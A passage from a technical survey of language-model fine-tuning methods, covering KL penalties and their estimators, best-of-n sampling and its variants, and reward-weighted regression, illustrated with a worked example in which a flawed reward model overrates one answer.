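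*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty and varies its strength by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. Training also discards low-scoring answers that have become too unlikely under the current policy compared with the policy that sampled them, which is another control tied to the recent policy.

Dropping the penalty makes most sense when a program can check the answer, because the reward then has less error to exploit. But a checkable reward does not protect skills it never measures. GLM-5's developers found that training on one goal after another could erode earlier abilities, and they added a final stage that trains the model to match its own earlier checkpoints. That stage pulled the model back toward those checkpoints, even though the reasoning stage used β = 0.

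### How the estimator can change the target

A nonzero β in a configuration file does not guarantee the intended penalty either. Programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, usually with one of three formulas that John Schulman popularized:

- K1 = ln(π/π0)
- K2 = ½ [ln(π/π0)]²
- K3 = π0/π − 1 + ln(π/π0)

The averages of K1 and K3 over the policy's samples both equal KL(π || π0). K3 is never negative and usually varies less, which makes it attractive for monitoring. But training uses the gradient, and an estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient.

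A program can add the KL estimate to the reward, which it treats as a constant, or to the loss, which it differentiates. Changing the policy changes both the value for each answer and how often each answer occurs, and the true KL depends on both. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the change in value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the gradient that each estimate gives on average when it is used in the loss. K1 gives a gradient of zero, so it adds noise and no penalty. K3 gives the gradient of KL(π0 || π), which has the arguments reversed. K2 gives the correct gradient, although it is the only one of the three whose average is not the true KL.

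K3 in the loss is the form that GRPO made popular, and its optimum is not the tilted distribution. Tang and Munos give the solution as π(y) = β π0(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example:

| Probability of D at the optimum | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended penalty, KL(π \|\| π0) | 0.083 | 0.999 |
| K3 in the loss, KL(π0 \|\| π) | 0.35 | 0.93 |

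At β = 1, the substitution makes D about four times as likely and cuts true quality from 0.58 to 0.36, because KL(π0 || π) only lightly penalizes adding probability to an answer that π0 rarely gives. At β = 0.1, the substitution helps slightly, because the same divergence heavily penalizes taking nearly all probability away from A, B and C. The mistake is therefore not equivalent to making the right penalty weaker or stronger.

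The difference has little visible effect while the policy stays close to π0, because the two divergences are nearly equal there. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, using K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as using the correct gradient. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two starting far apart. There, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using K3 in the loss made little progress.

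Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four combinations on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training on mathematics problems with fresh samples:

| Estimator and place | Expected gradient of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best scores of the four |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
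| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β tested |
| K3 in the loss | That of KL(π0 \|\| π), token by token | Stable, lower scores |

They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to high bias and variance. Their derivation also suggests a more specific cause. For a one-token answer, the penalty's gradient is the gradient of KL(π || π0) minus KL(π0 || π). The second term grows without limit as the policy's probability of an answer approaches zero, so subtracting it rewards the policy for making that answer less likely.

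At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for the Qwen model. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues could not explain the gap from the two quantities they tracked, entropy and KL(π0 || π). They also found that scores fell as β rose, and that training without a penalty did best in a further test on code reasoning. But in asynchronous training, where the samples come from a policy several updates old, both stable combinations prevented failures that occurred without a penalty.

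In a long answer, an early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore the penalties on them. A penalty in the loss usually omits this effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies K3 by the ratio π/π_old, which corrects the gradient for each token taken alone but still omits the effect on later tokens. Putting K1 in the reward accounts for that effect.

That advice does not carry over directly to standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Shah and colleagues used a baseline without this division in their main experiments. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that adding the penalty to the reward before the division changes the group's mean and standard deviation and distorts the objective, and this setup collapsed in their experiments. They instead compute the advantage from the original reward, then subtract from each token's advantage the sum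 of β ln(π/π0) over that token and all later ones.

### Staying close without a penalty

Even without a KL penalty (β = 0), policy-gradient training often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO, using right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning on answers from outside sources. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up objects. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs.

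The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0 || π), measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The choice of algorithm affected forgetting only by changing this divergence. In the small experiment, the researchers could calculate the perfectly accurate labels closest to the original model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

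GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning both in using the model's own samples and in pushing down wrong answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task:

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own current samples** | "1–0 Reinforce": small KL, little forgetting | GRPO: small KL, little forgetting |
| **Fixed outside data** | Supervised fine-tuning: larger KL, more forgetting | SimPO, a preference method: larger KL, more forgetting |

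In the four-way comparison, the results differ depending on whether sampling is on-policy but barely change with the use of negative examples, so the advantage comes from on-policy sampling. A concurrent paper by Lai and colleagues attributes the advantage to negative examples instead. The comparison is direct evidence against that view, but it covers only one task and one small model.

The result matters for filtering methods because 1–0 Reinforce is rejection sampling fine-tuning with new samples at every step. It gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that filtering samples from a model π0 produces the distribution closest to π0, measured by KL(q || π0), among all distributions whose samples always pass the filter. In the example, filtering for scores of at least 1 gives a distribution 0.92 nats from π0, while always answering B, which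 also passes every time, gives one 1.20 nats away.

Their theorem that policy gradients converge to this closest solution is harder to apply. It requires pass-or-fail rewards and a convex set of possible policies, and the proof treats training as a series of complete fits to the filtered distribution. Ordinary gradient steps favor B over the equally good but rarer C, whereas the closest solution preserves their original ratio. "Closest" also means closest among the policies that earn the maximum reward. With the graded reward in the example, only one policy does, and it is 3.91 nats away.

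Shenfeld and colleagues did not test training on samples from a somewhat earlier version of the model. Rejection sampling fine-tuning usually trains on such samples, because it takes many gradient steps on each large round of samples. Their experiment therefore supports rejection sampling fine-tuning with frequent resampling more strongly than it supports the usual method.

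## Best-of-n sampling: choosing one answer from many

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself stays at π0. The answers users see still follow a different distribution, because the selection step favors high scores. This is also a tilted distribution, but its reward differs from the reward model's, and n controls how far it lies from π0.

### The distribution of the winner

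Let F(r) be the probability that a single answer drawn from π0 scores r or less. The highest of n independent scores is r or less only when all n are, so its cumulative distribution is F(r)^n. The probability that the highest score is exactly r is F(r)^n minus the probability that all n answers score below r.

In the worked example with n = 4, A wins only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.60^4 = 0.130. The winner scores 1 or less if none of the draws is D, which has probability 0.98^4 = 0.922. The difference, 0.793, is the probability that B or C wins. Ties break at random, so B and C split it in the same ratio as under π0, with 0.626 for B and 0.167 for C. D wins with the remaining probability, 0.078.

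A real language model has so many possible answers that each one is very unlikely, and a reward model rarely gives two of them exactly the same score. In that case the formula becomes

π(y) = π0(y) · n · F(r(y))^(n−1)

Since F^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) ln F), the best-of-n distribution is the tilted distribution for the reward ln F, with β = 1/(n−1) and Z = 1/n. Best-of-n therefore samples exactly from the optimum of KL-regularized RL with ln F in place of the original reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *BOND* and add a correction term that keeps it exact when the same answer can be drawn more than once.

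F depends only on how an answer ranks among the model's other answers to the same prompt. If the reward model gave D a score of 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return D 7.8% of the time, while the tilted distribution at β = 1 would return it almost every time. Rescaling the rewards also has no effect, so best-of-n does not require matching β to the scale of the reward.

The logarithm makes differences among poor answers count for more than differences among good ones. ln F rises by 1.61 from the 10th percentile to the median, but by 0.69 from the median to the top. In the example, best-of-4 is equivalent to KL-regularized RL at β = 1/3 with a reward that puts B 0.76 above A and D 0.21 above B. Both gaps are 1 in the proxy reward. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make best-of-n more robust to reward hacking. A bound on how much an answer's probability can grow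 supports a limited version of this claim. Best-of-n can select an answer only if at least one draw produces it, so the answer's probability can grow at most n-fold, whatever its score. Best-of-4 therefore cannot give D a probability above 0.08, though the bound becomes looser as n grows.

### Distance from the reference model

The KL divergence from π0 is the average of ln(n F^(n−1)) over the winners. For a winner, F behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. This gives

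KL(π || π0) = ln n − (n−1)/n

| n | Formula, in nats | Actual KL in the example | Probability of D in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.19 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 0.73 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 3.91 | 1.00 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers have treated it as always exact. With two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are very unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ.

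Long, varied answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones do not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was loose for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model even at n of about 20. They propose an estimate that also uses the winning answer's probability under π0, and it closely matched the true value in their tests.

Ties between different answers have the same effect as repeated answers. Suppose a checker scores each answer 0 or 1 and the model's success rate is p. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the distribution of correct answers under π0, and its distance from π0 never exceeds ln(1/p). At a success rate of 0.5, that limit is 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64.

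The error has made best-of-n look worse than it is in the many comparisons that plot reward against KL and use the formula for best-of-n. The true divergence is at most the formula's value, so best-of-n gains at least as much reward per nat as those plots show.

### Compared with the tilted distribution

No distribution has a higher mean proxy reward at a given KL from π0 than the tilted distribution for that reward. In the example, a β of about 0.6 gives the same KL as best-of-4:

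| | Reference model | Best-of-4 | Tilted, β ≈ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.130 | 0.189 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.626 | 0.501 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.167 | 0.134 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.078 | 0.177 |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.42 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| True quality | 0.38 | 0.793 | 0.634 |
| KL from π0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The tilted distribution gains 0.04 more proxy reward than best-of-4 by producing D more than twice as often. If D's high score were correct, the tilted distribution would be the better choice. Here the score is wrong, and best-of-4 has much higher true quality because its selection doesn't depend on how far D's score exceeds the others.

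Best-of-n does better when the measure is win rate, the probability that its answer scores higher than a single answer from π0, with ties counting half. Beirami and colleagues prove that this rate is at most n/(n+1). Intuitively, of n + 1 draws, n belong to best-of-n and one to the reference model, and each is equally likely to be the highest. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal in trading win rate against KL. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers the number of samples and concludes that, among methods that can only draw and score answers, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier work had found it suboptimal for mean reward.

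Best-of-n achieves a slightly lower win rate than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence from π0. When ties are negligible, the win rate is the mean of F, so the optimal policy tilts π0 by exp(F/β), while best-of-n tilts it by a power of F. At a win rate of 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.636 nats for best-of-4 and 0.617 nats for the optimal policy.

A random number of draws closes most of that gap. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, works as follows:

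1. Draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1.
2. Sample that many answers from π0.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

If rewards under π0 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's reward x has the density (μx + 1) exp(μ(x − 1)), which is close to an exponential tilt. The method's KL divergence from π0 is then at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same mean reward. Khalaf and colleagues describe the method as a way to approximate the result of RLHF without training. The approximation holds only for evenly spread rewards. Developers can make any reward evenly spread by replacing each score with its rank, but the method then approximates the tilted distribution for the ranks, not for the original scores. Like best-of-n, it selects the highest score regardless of how much higher it is.

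### When the two distributions coincide

The formula for the winner also shows that best-of-n matches the tilted distribution for the original reward if ln F increases linearly with the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case for outputs with distinct rewards. The reward must have a maximum, and the amount by which answers fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n−1). Mediocre answers can then be common, but there can be no long tail of exceptionally high scores. When such a tail exists, the tilted distribution favors it far more than best-of-n does.

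In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) study very long answers, assuming that a model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They let n grow as exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens in the answer and δ is a fixed number of nats per token. As m increases, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones, with rewards that add up over neighboring contexts.

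These theorems offer limited reassurance about real systems. Reaching a distance of 0.05 nats per token from π0 would take about 72 billion samples for a 500-token answer. The total distance from π0 is at most ln n, so for any practical n, both distributions are close to π0 per token in a long answer, and therefore close to each other. Small differences per token can still add up to a large difference over the whole answer. The assumption about rewards also excludes most of what reward models judge, such as the correctness of an argument, which is not a sum of scores for short passages.

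One step in the proof by Yang and colleagues needs none of these assumptions. If a method stays within the same KL budget as the tilted distribution and its mean reward is lower by ε, then its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. In the example, a shortfall of 0.04 at β = 0.6 limits the divergence to about 0.07 nats, and the actual value is 0.06. Yet the probabilities that the two distributions assign to D differ by a factor of more than two. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee similar probabilities for rare answers, including the ones that exploit the reward model.

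### Soft best-of-n

Developers who want the tilted distribution for the original reward can approximate it by making the selection random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n answers from π0 and returning one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. With a very large β, the choice is nearly uniform, so the output approximately follows π0. For any fixed β, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows.

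The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The KL divergence from the tilted distribution to soft best-of-n is at most ln(1 + v²/n), where v is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under π0 divided by its mean. In the example with β = 1 and n = 4, soft best-of-n gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.41, 0.43, 0.11 and 0.05. The tilted distribution gives them 0.34, 0.46, 0.12 and 0.08. The divergence is 0.02 nats, and the bound is 0.10.

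Smaller values of β need many more draws. At β = 0.25, the bound for four draws is 2.02 nats. The tilted distribution would give D a probability of 0.74, but only 8% of batches of four contain D, so no selection rule can return it more often than that.

Adjusting n alone does not produce the same distributions. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers, where the best answer has a probability of 0.05 and a far higher reward than the other two. Ordinary best-of-n falls clearly short of the best possible reward for its KL until n reaches about 50. The soft version stays close to the optimum if β is large enough for the number of draws. It also responds to the size of the reward, which helps only if the size is informative. But developers can use the second setting, β, to limit how much they rely on a doubtful reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing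 Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Training the winner's distribution into the weights

Developers can draw n answers during training instead of at every use, by teaching a model to produce in a single draw what best-of-n would have returned. These methods target π_n, the distribution of the answers best-of-n selects, and differ mainly in how they measure the distance to it.

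| Method | What it minimizes | How it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on winners | Forward KL, KL(π_n \|\| π) | Draw n answers, train on the best |
| vBoN | Reverse KL, KL(π \|\| π_n) | PPO with a reward based on rank |
| BOND | A weighted average of the two | Both kinds of update together |
| BoNBoN | Forward KL plus a loss on pairs | Train on the best, and compare it with the worst |

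A model flexible enough to match π_n would reach it by minimizing the KL divergence in either direction. The results differ in practice because training is noisy and incomplete. The simplest choice is supervised training on the winners, which is one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning that keeps the best answer to each prompt. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method did not achieve a good balance between reward and KL in its experiments.

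Their own method, vBoN, uses the reverse direction. Its objective has a simple lower bound:

(n−1) E_π[ln F] − KL(π || π0)

This is the objective of KL-regularized RL multiplied by n − 1, so existing PPO software can optimize it once F is available. The program estimates F by drawing answers from π0 in advance and counting how many score below a given one. Raising n requires no extra samples because n is only a coefficient in this method, but the estimate of F limits what a large n can achieve. With 32 samples per prompt, the program cannot distinguish among answers in roughly the top 3%, which matter most at n = 100. Amini and colleagues found that 32 samples still gave competitive results at n = 10 and that their estimates of F stopped changing at about 250 samples.

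In a comparison of four training methods on a small GPT-2 model that writes positive movie reviews, vBoN produced half the points on the frontier of reward against KL. PPO with the ordinary reward produced 33%, DPO (which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers) 10%, and BoNBoN 7%. True best-of-n still did better than all four. In one example summary of a Reddit post, the evaluation reward was 4.59 for PPO, 6.79 for vBoN and 9.18 for best-of-n, so training recovered only part of the gain from best-of-n.

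BOND combines forward and reverse KL because Sessa and colleagues expected forward KL alone to spread the policy too widely and reverse KL alone to narrow it too much. In a summarization test with n = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences. It also raised the average rank of the answers about as much as reverse KL alone, while forward KL alone raised it less.

The practical version, J-BOND, uses only three samples per prompt, two from an anchor model and one from the policy. The supervised part trains on the better of the two anchor answers. The policy-gradient part gives the policy's answer a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and zero otherwise. The anchor then moves a small step toward the policy. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND gained more reward at a given KL than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train its Gemma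 1.1 models.

Moving the anchor each round removes the fixed limit on distance from the original model. Applying best-of-n to the output of best-of-n is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original model, so ten exact rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1024, which always returns D in the example. As with EM, the developer must decide when to stop.

BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, trains on the best of n answers and also compares it with the worst. It computes ln π − ln π0 for each of the two and trains the difference between these values toward a target. The formula for π_n sets this target at (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), which is 5.5 at n = 4. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little effect on other features of the text. In the summarization experiments by Amini and colleagues, BoNBoN was competitive at low sampling temperatures but fell well behind at high ones.

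All these methods also reduce the developer's control. With best-of-n, a developer can change n or replace a faulty reward model immediately, and every answer is a sample from π0. A trained model has to generalize the selection rule to new prompts, and it is no longer guaranteed to raise any answer's probability by at most a factor of n.

### Training a model that will be sampled n times

Training can also prepare a model for best-of-n sampling rather than replace it. Ordinary training raises the expected reward of a single answer, but if a system will draw 32 answers and return the best, a model that gives the same good answer every time gains nothing from the other 31. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, therefore train the model to maximize the expected reward of the best of the n answers.

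Selecting a maximum has no useful gradient, so for general rewards Chow and colleagues replace the winner's distribution with an approximation they can differentiate, π(y) exp(λQ(y)). Here Q is the probability that an answer scores at least as well as another from the same model, and λ grows with n. With right-or-wrong rewards and a perfect checker, no approximation is necessary. If the success rate is p, the winner is correct with probability 1 − (1−p)^n, and a small increase in p raises this probability by about n(1−p)^(n−1) times as much. At n = 32, this factor is 23 for a prompt with a success rate of 1% and almost zero for one at 50%, so training concentrates on hard prompts.

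For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the MATH benchmark, the method raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, the same measure with 16 answers rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. Even after training, the scoring model picked a correct answer for fewer than half of the MATH problems that had one among the 32, so a better scorer could have raised accuracy far more than the new training objective did.

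The scorer that picks the answer when the model is used can differ from the reward used in training. If training can measure true quality, the model can learn to compensate for the scorer's mistakes. In the example, D wins whenever it appears, so training on the winner's true quality would strongly discourage the model from producing D.

### Choosing n

Best-of-n takes compute proportional to n, but its benefits grow much more slowly. Each doubling of n adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the formula for the distance from π0. The upper limit on win rate rises from 0.80 at n = 4 to 0.94 at n = 16 and 0.985 at n = 64. With an imperfect reward model, a larger n can even reduce true quality, which peaks at n = 7 in the example.

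A fixed n is not the cheapest way to raise the score. Beirami and colleagues analyze an alternative, rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first that reaches a set threshold. If a fraction w of answers reach it, the method needs 1/w draws on average and ends up ln(1/w) nats from π0. The table compares the methods at a win rate of 0.8, assuming that ties are negligible:

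| Method | Average draws | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewind-and-repeat, w = 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.916 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.636 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.67 | 4.67 | 0.618 |

Rewind-and-repeat suits cases where saving computation matters more than staying close to π0. It can also be safer than one would expect from its KL. With a threshold of 1 in the example, it stops at the first B, C or D and reaches an average true quality of 0.95 with an average of 2.5 draws. Best-of-4 reaches only 0.79, mainly because all four draws are A 13% of the time, whereas rewind-and-repeat never returns A. Best-of-4 also returns D somewhat more often, 7.8% of the time against 5%, because it keeps drawing after it has found a correct answer. But rewind-and-repeat needs a given score to mean the same thing for every prompt, which is not true of most reward models. Best-of-n only needs the answers to each prompt to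 be ranked correctly.

The best n also depends on the prompt and on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. When Chow and colleagues searched for the best temperature and n for each MATH problem, easy problems did well at low temperatures with almost any n, while hard ones tended to need both a higher temperature and more samples. Raising the temperature makes the distribution that the n answers come from more random, so the KL formula then gives the distance from that distribution, not from the original π0.

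## Reward-weighted regression: training on every sample in proportion to its reward

Reward-weighted regression uses a formula to convert each sample's reward into a training weight, so the size of the reward matters, whereas best-of-n sampling uses the reward only to rank answers. The formula determines the target distribution for one round of training. How far the model finally moves from π0 depends on the number of rounds.

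### From robot arms to language models

Peters and Schaal built the method on Dayan and Hinton's EM framework, which requires positive rewards. Their reward was the negative of a cost with no upper limit, so adding a constant could not make every reward positive. Instead, they weighted each sample by exp(−cost/β). With a linear control rule, each round became an ordinary weighted linear regression. After every round, they reset β to the weighted average cost, so the weights grew more selective as the robot improved. On a small test problem, learning converged about four times as fast as with a fixed β.

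*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced MPO, in which the developer chooses a KL limit ε for each round instead of choosing β. For a single prompt, the program finds β by minimizing βε + β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the current policy. In the worked example, a limit of 0.17 nats gives β = 1 and a limit of 0.49 gives about 0.6. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would multiply β by 10 and leave the target unchanged, so the developer can choose ε without knowing the scale of the reward. MPO also sets a KL limit on the fitting step, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues found made training much more stable. *V-MPO* (2019) adapted the method to learn from the current policy's own samples.

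Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Peng and colleagues, subtracts a baseline from the reward before exponentiating it and keeps a buffer of samples from recent policies. Plain reward-weighted regression had performed poorly with neural networks. With these changes, the average return on a simulated two-legged walker rose from 406 to 5,813.

| Version | Weight on a sample | How β is set | Source of the samples |
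|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Schaal | exp(−cost/β) | Recomputed every round | Current policy |
| MPO | exp(value/β), normalized in each situation | From a KL limit | Stored situations, with new actions from the current policy |
| AWR | exp((reward − baseline)/β), at most 20 | Fixed at 0.05 | The last 50,000 steps, from several policies |

The same idea covers many methods for language models. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses reward-weighted regression to connect ordinary supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes supervised training on positively rewarded answers as fitting the model to the sampling distribution multiplied by the reward. *wd1* (2025) uses exponential weights to train diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in a whole passage. Most of the language-model methods that Wang, Chen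 and colleagues (2026) list in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* use weights of 0 or 1, which makes them rejection sampling fine-tuning.

### What the weights decide

Fitting a model exactly to weighted samples multiplies the sampling distribution by the weights and rescales the result to sum to 1. In the example, one exact round from π0 gives:

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward |
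|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (π0 unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| exp(r), β = 1 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 0.122 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| r | 0 | 0.714 | 0.190 | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| r + 1 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.113 | 0.042 | 0.62 |
| r + 10 | 0.576 | 0.317 | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.45 |

Exponential weights produce the tilted distribution. Raw rewards eliminate A, because its reward is zero, and no later round can bring it back.

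The last three rows use the same reward with different constants added. With weights of r + c, one round raises the mean reward by exactly Var(r)/(E[r] + c), where the variance and mean of r are taken under the sampling policy. A large constant therefore nearly stops learning. This makes weighting by raw reward better suited to a checker or a rating scale with a meaningful zero than to a reward model trained on comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary.

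With exponential weights, subtracting a baseline b from the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the target probabilities for that prompt. It multiplies all the prompt's weights by exp(−b/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities. But the factor does not cancel in the training loss, which pools many prompts. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a second prompt 3 points higher than the corresponding answer to the first. The offset is meaningless, but at β = 1 it makes the second prompt's weights about 20 times as large, which gives that prompt 95% of the total weight. This would not affect a model that could fit both prompts perfectly, but a real model, with limited capacity and training time, would mostly learn the second.

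Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes the offset, but prompts with more varied scores still get more total weight. At β = 0.25, the example prompt would have 15 times the total weight of a prompt whose answers all scored the same. Dividing the weights by their sum for each prompt makes the totals equal, and MPO does the equivalent for each situation a robot faces. When Peng and colleagues removed the baseline from AWR, performance dropped noticeably. Since the baseline cancels within a situation, it probably helped by balancing the weight between situations better and by interacting with the limit on weights.

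### What repeated rounds do

In the usual form of the algorithm, each round draws its samples from the policy that the previous round produced. With exact fits and exponential weights, the first two rounds give

π1 ∝ π0 exp(r/β)

π2 ∝ π1 exp(r/β) ∝ π0 exp(2r/β)

The symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to 1". After k rounds,

πk ∝ π0 exp(k·r/β)

This is the tilted distribution for a temperature of β/k. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) states the one-round rule for another family of generative models and notes that it holds only under ideal conditions. At β = 1, the example goes as follows:

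| Rounds | Effective β | A | B | C | D | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 0.122 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.493 | 0.131 | 0.243 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.037 | 0.370 | 0.099 | 0.495 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.202 | 0.054 | 0.736 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 3.90 |

The β in the configuration file stays at 1 throughout, so readers who know β but not the number of rounds can tell little about how close the final model is to the original. MPO's KL limits have the same problem because they also restrict distance from the current policy, not from the original model.

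If the developer instead draws every round's samples from π0, the target remains the tilted distribution at β, and further rounds only reduce the sampling error. AWR falls between the two cases. Its target reweights the average of several recent policies, so old samples slow the policy's movement until they leave the buffer. Peng and colleagues found that larger buffers made training more stable but could slow it, and that small buffers sometimes made it unstable.

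Similarly, when samples are weighted by their raw reward r, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π0·r^k, which is the tilted distribution for the reward ln r at a temperature of 1/k.

### Where repetition leads

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that expected reward converges to its maximum over repeated rounds with positive raw rewards. The proof assumes that the starting policy gives every action some probability and that each round fits its target exactly, without the errors a neural network introduces. Expected reward never falls between rounds, and it rises whenever the expected returns of the available actions differ. With finitely many situations and actions, the gap to the maximum shrinks at least geometrically.

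The example shows the mechanism, although A's zero reward falls outside the theorem. D's reward is twice B's, so each round halves the ratio of B's probability to D's. The ratio starts at 15, so D overtakes B in the fourth round. Adding 1 to every reward delays this to the seventh round, and adding 10 delays it to the 32nd. Štrupl and colleagues warn of this slowdown. The theorem's optimum is the policy that maximizes the supplied reward, which here means always answering D.

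Štrupl and colleagues left out exponential weights because these can change which policy is best. Peters and Schaal had claimed that a suitable increasing transformation of the reward would not do this, but Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action's reward varies by chance. Exponential weights then produce the optimistic bias that Levine describes. This problem does not arise when each answer has a fixed score.

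Real training also stops each round before the fit is exact. Wang and colleagues analyze this case using raw rewards and S gradient steps on each round's samples. The first step in each round is an ordinary policy-gradient step for the expected reward. With S = 1, the method is therefore REINFORCE, and as S grows, it approaches exact reward-weighted regression. They prove that for any fixed S, the policy converges to the best action, and its gap from the optimum eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of gradient steps.

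REINFORCE can be much slower early in training. Let x be the starting probability of the best of K actions. As x shrinks, the number of steps REINFORCE needs grows at least as fast as 1/x^(K−1). With S proportional to 1/x, the number of steps needed grows no faster than (1/x) ln(1/x). With four actions, halving x multiplies the first bound by eight but only slightly more than doubles the second. REINFORCE is slow here because of the coverage collapse described earlier. An accurate fit to the weighted samples avoids this collapse because the best action has the largest weight and always becomes more likely. In one simulation, REINFORCE stalled for a long time at the second-best action, while training with S = 512 made steady progress.

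This goes against the usual advice to keep samples fresh. But the analysis uses exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for each action, and Wang and colleagues leave open how far it applies to realistic training. A program that samples a few dozen answers may never draw the rare best one. Faster progress toward the top-scoring answer is also a disadvantage when that score is a mistake, as with D.

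### How many samples really count

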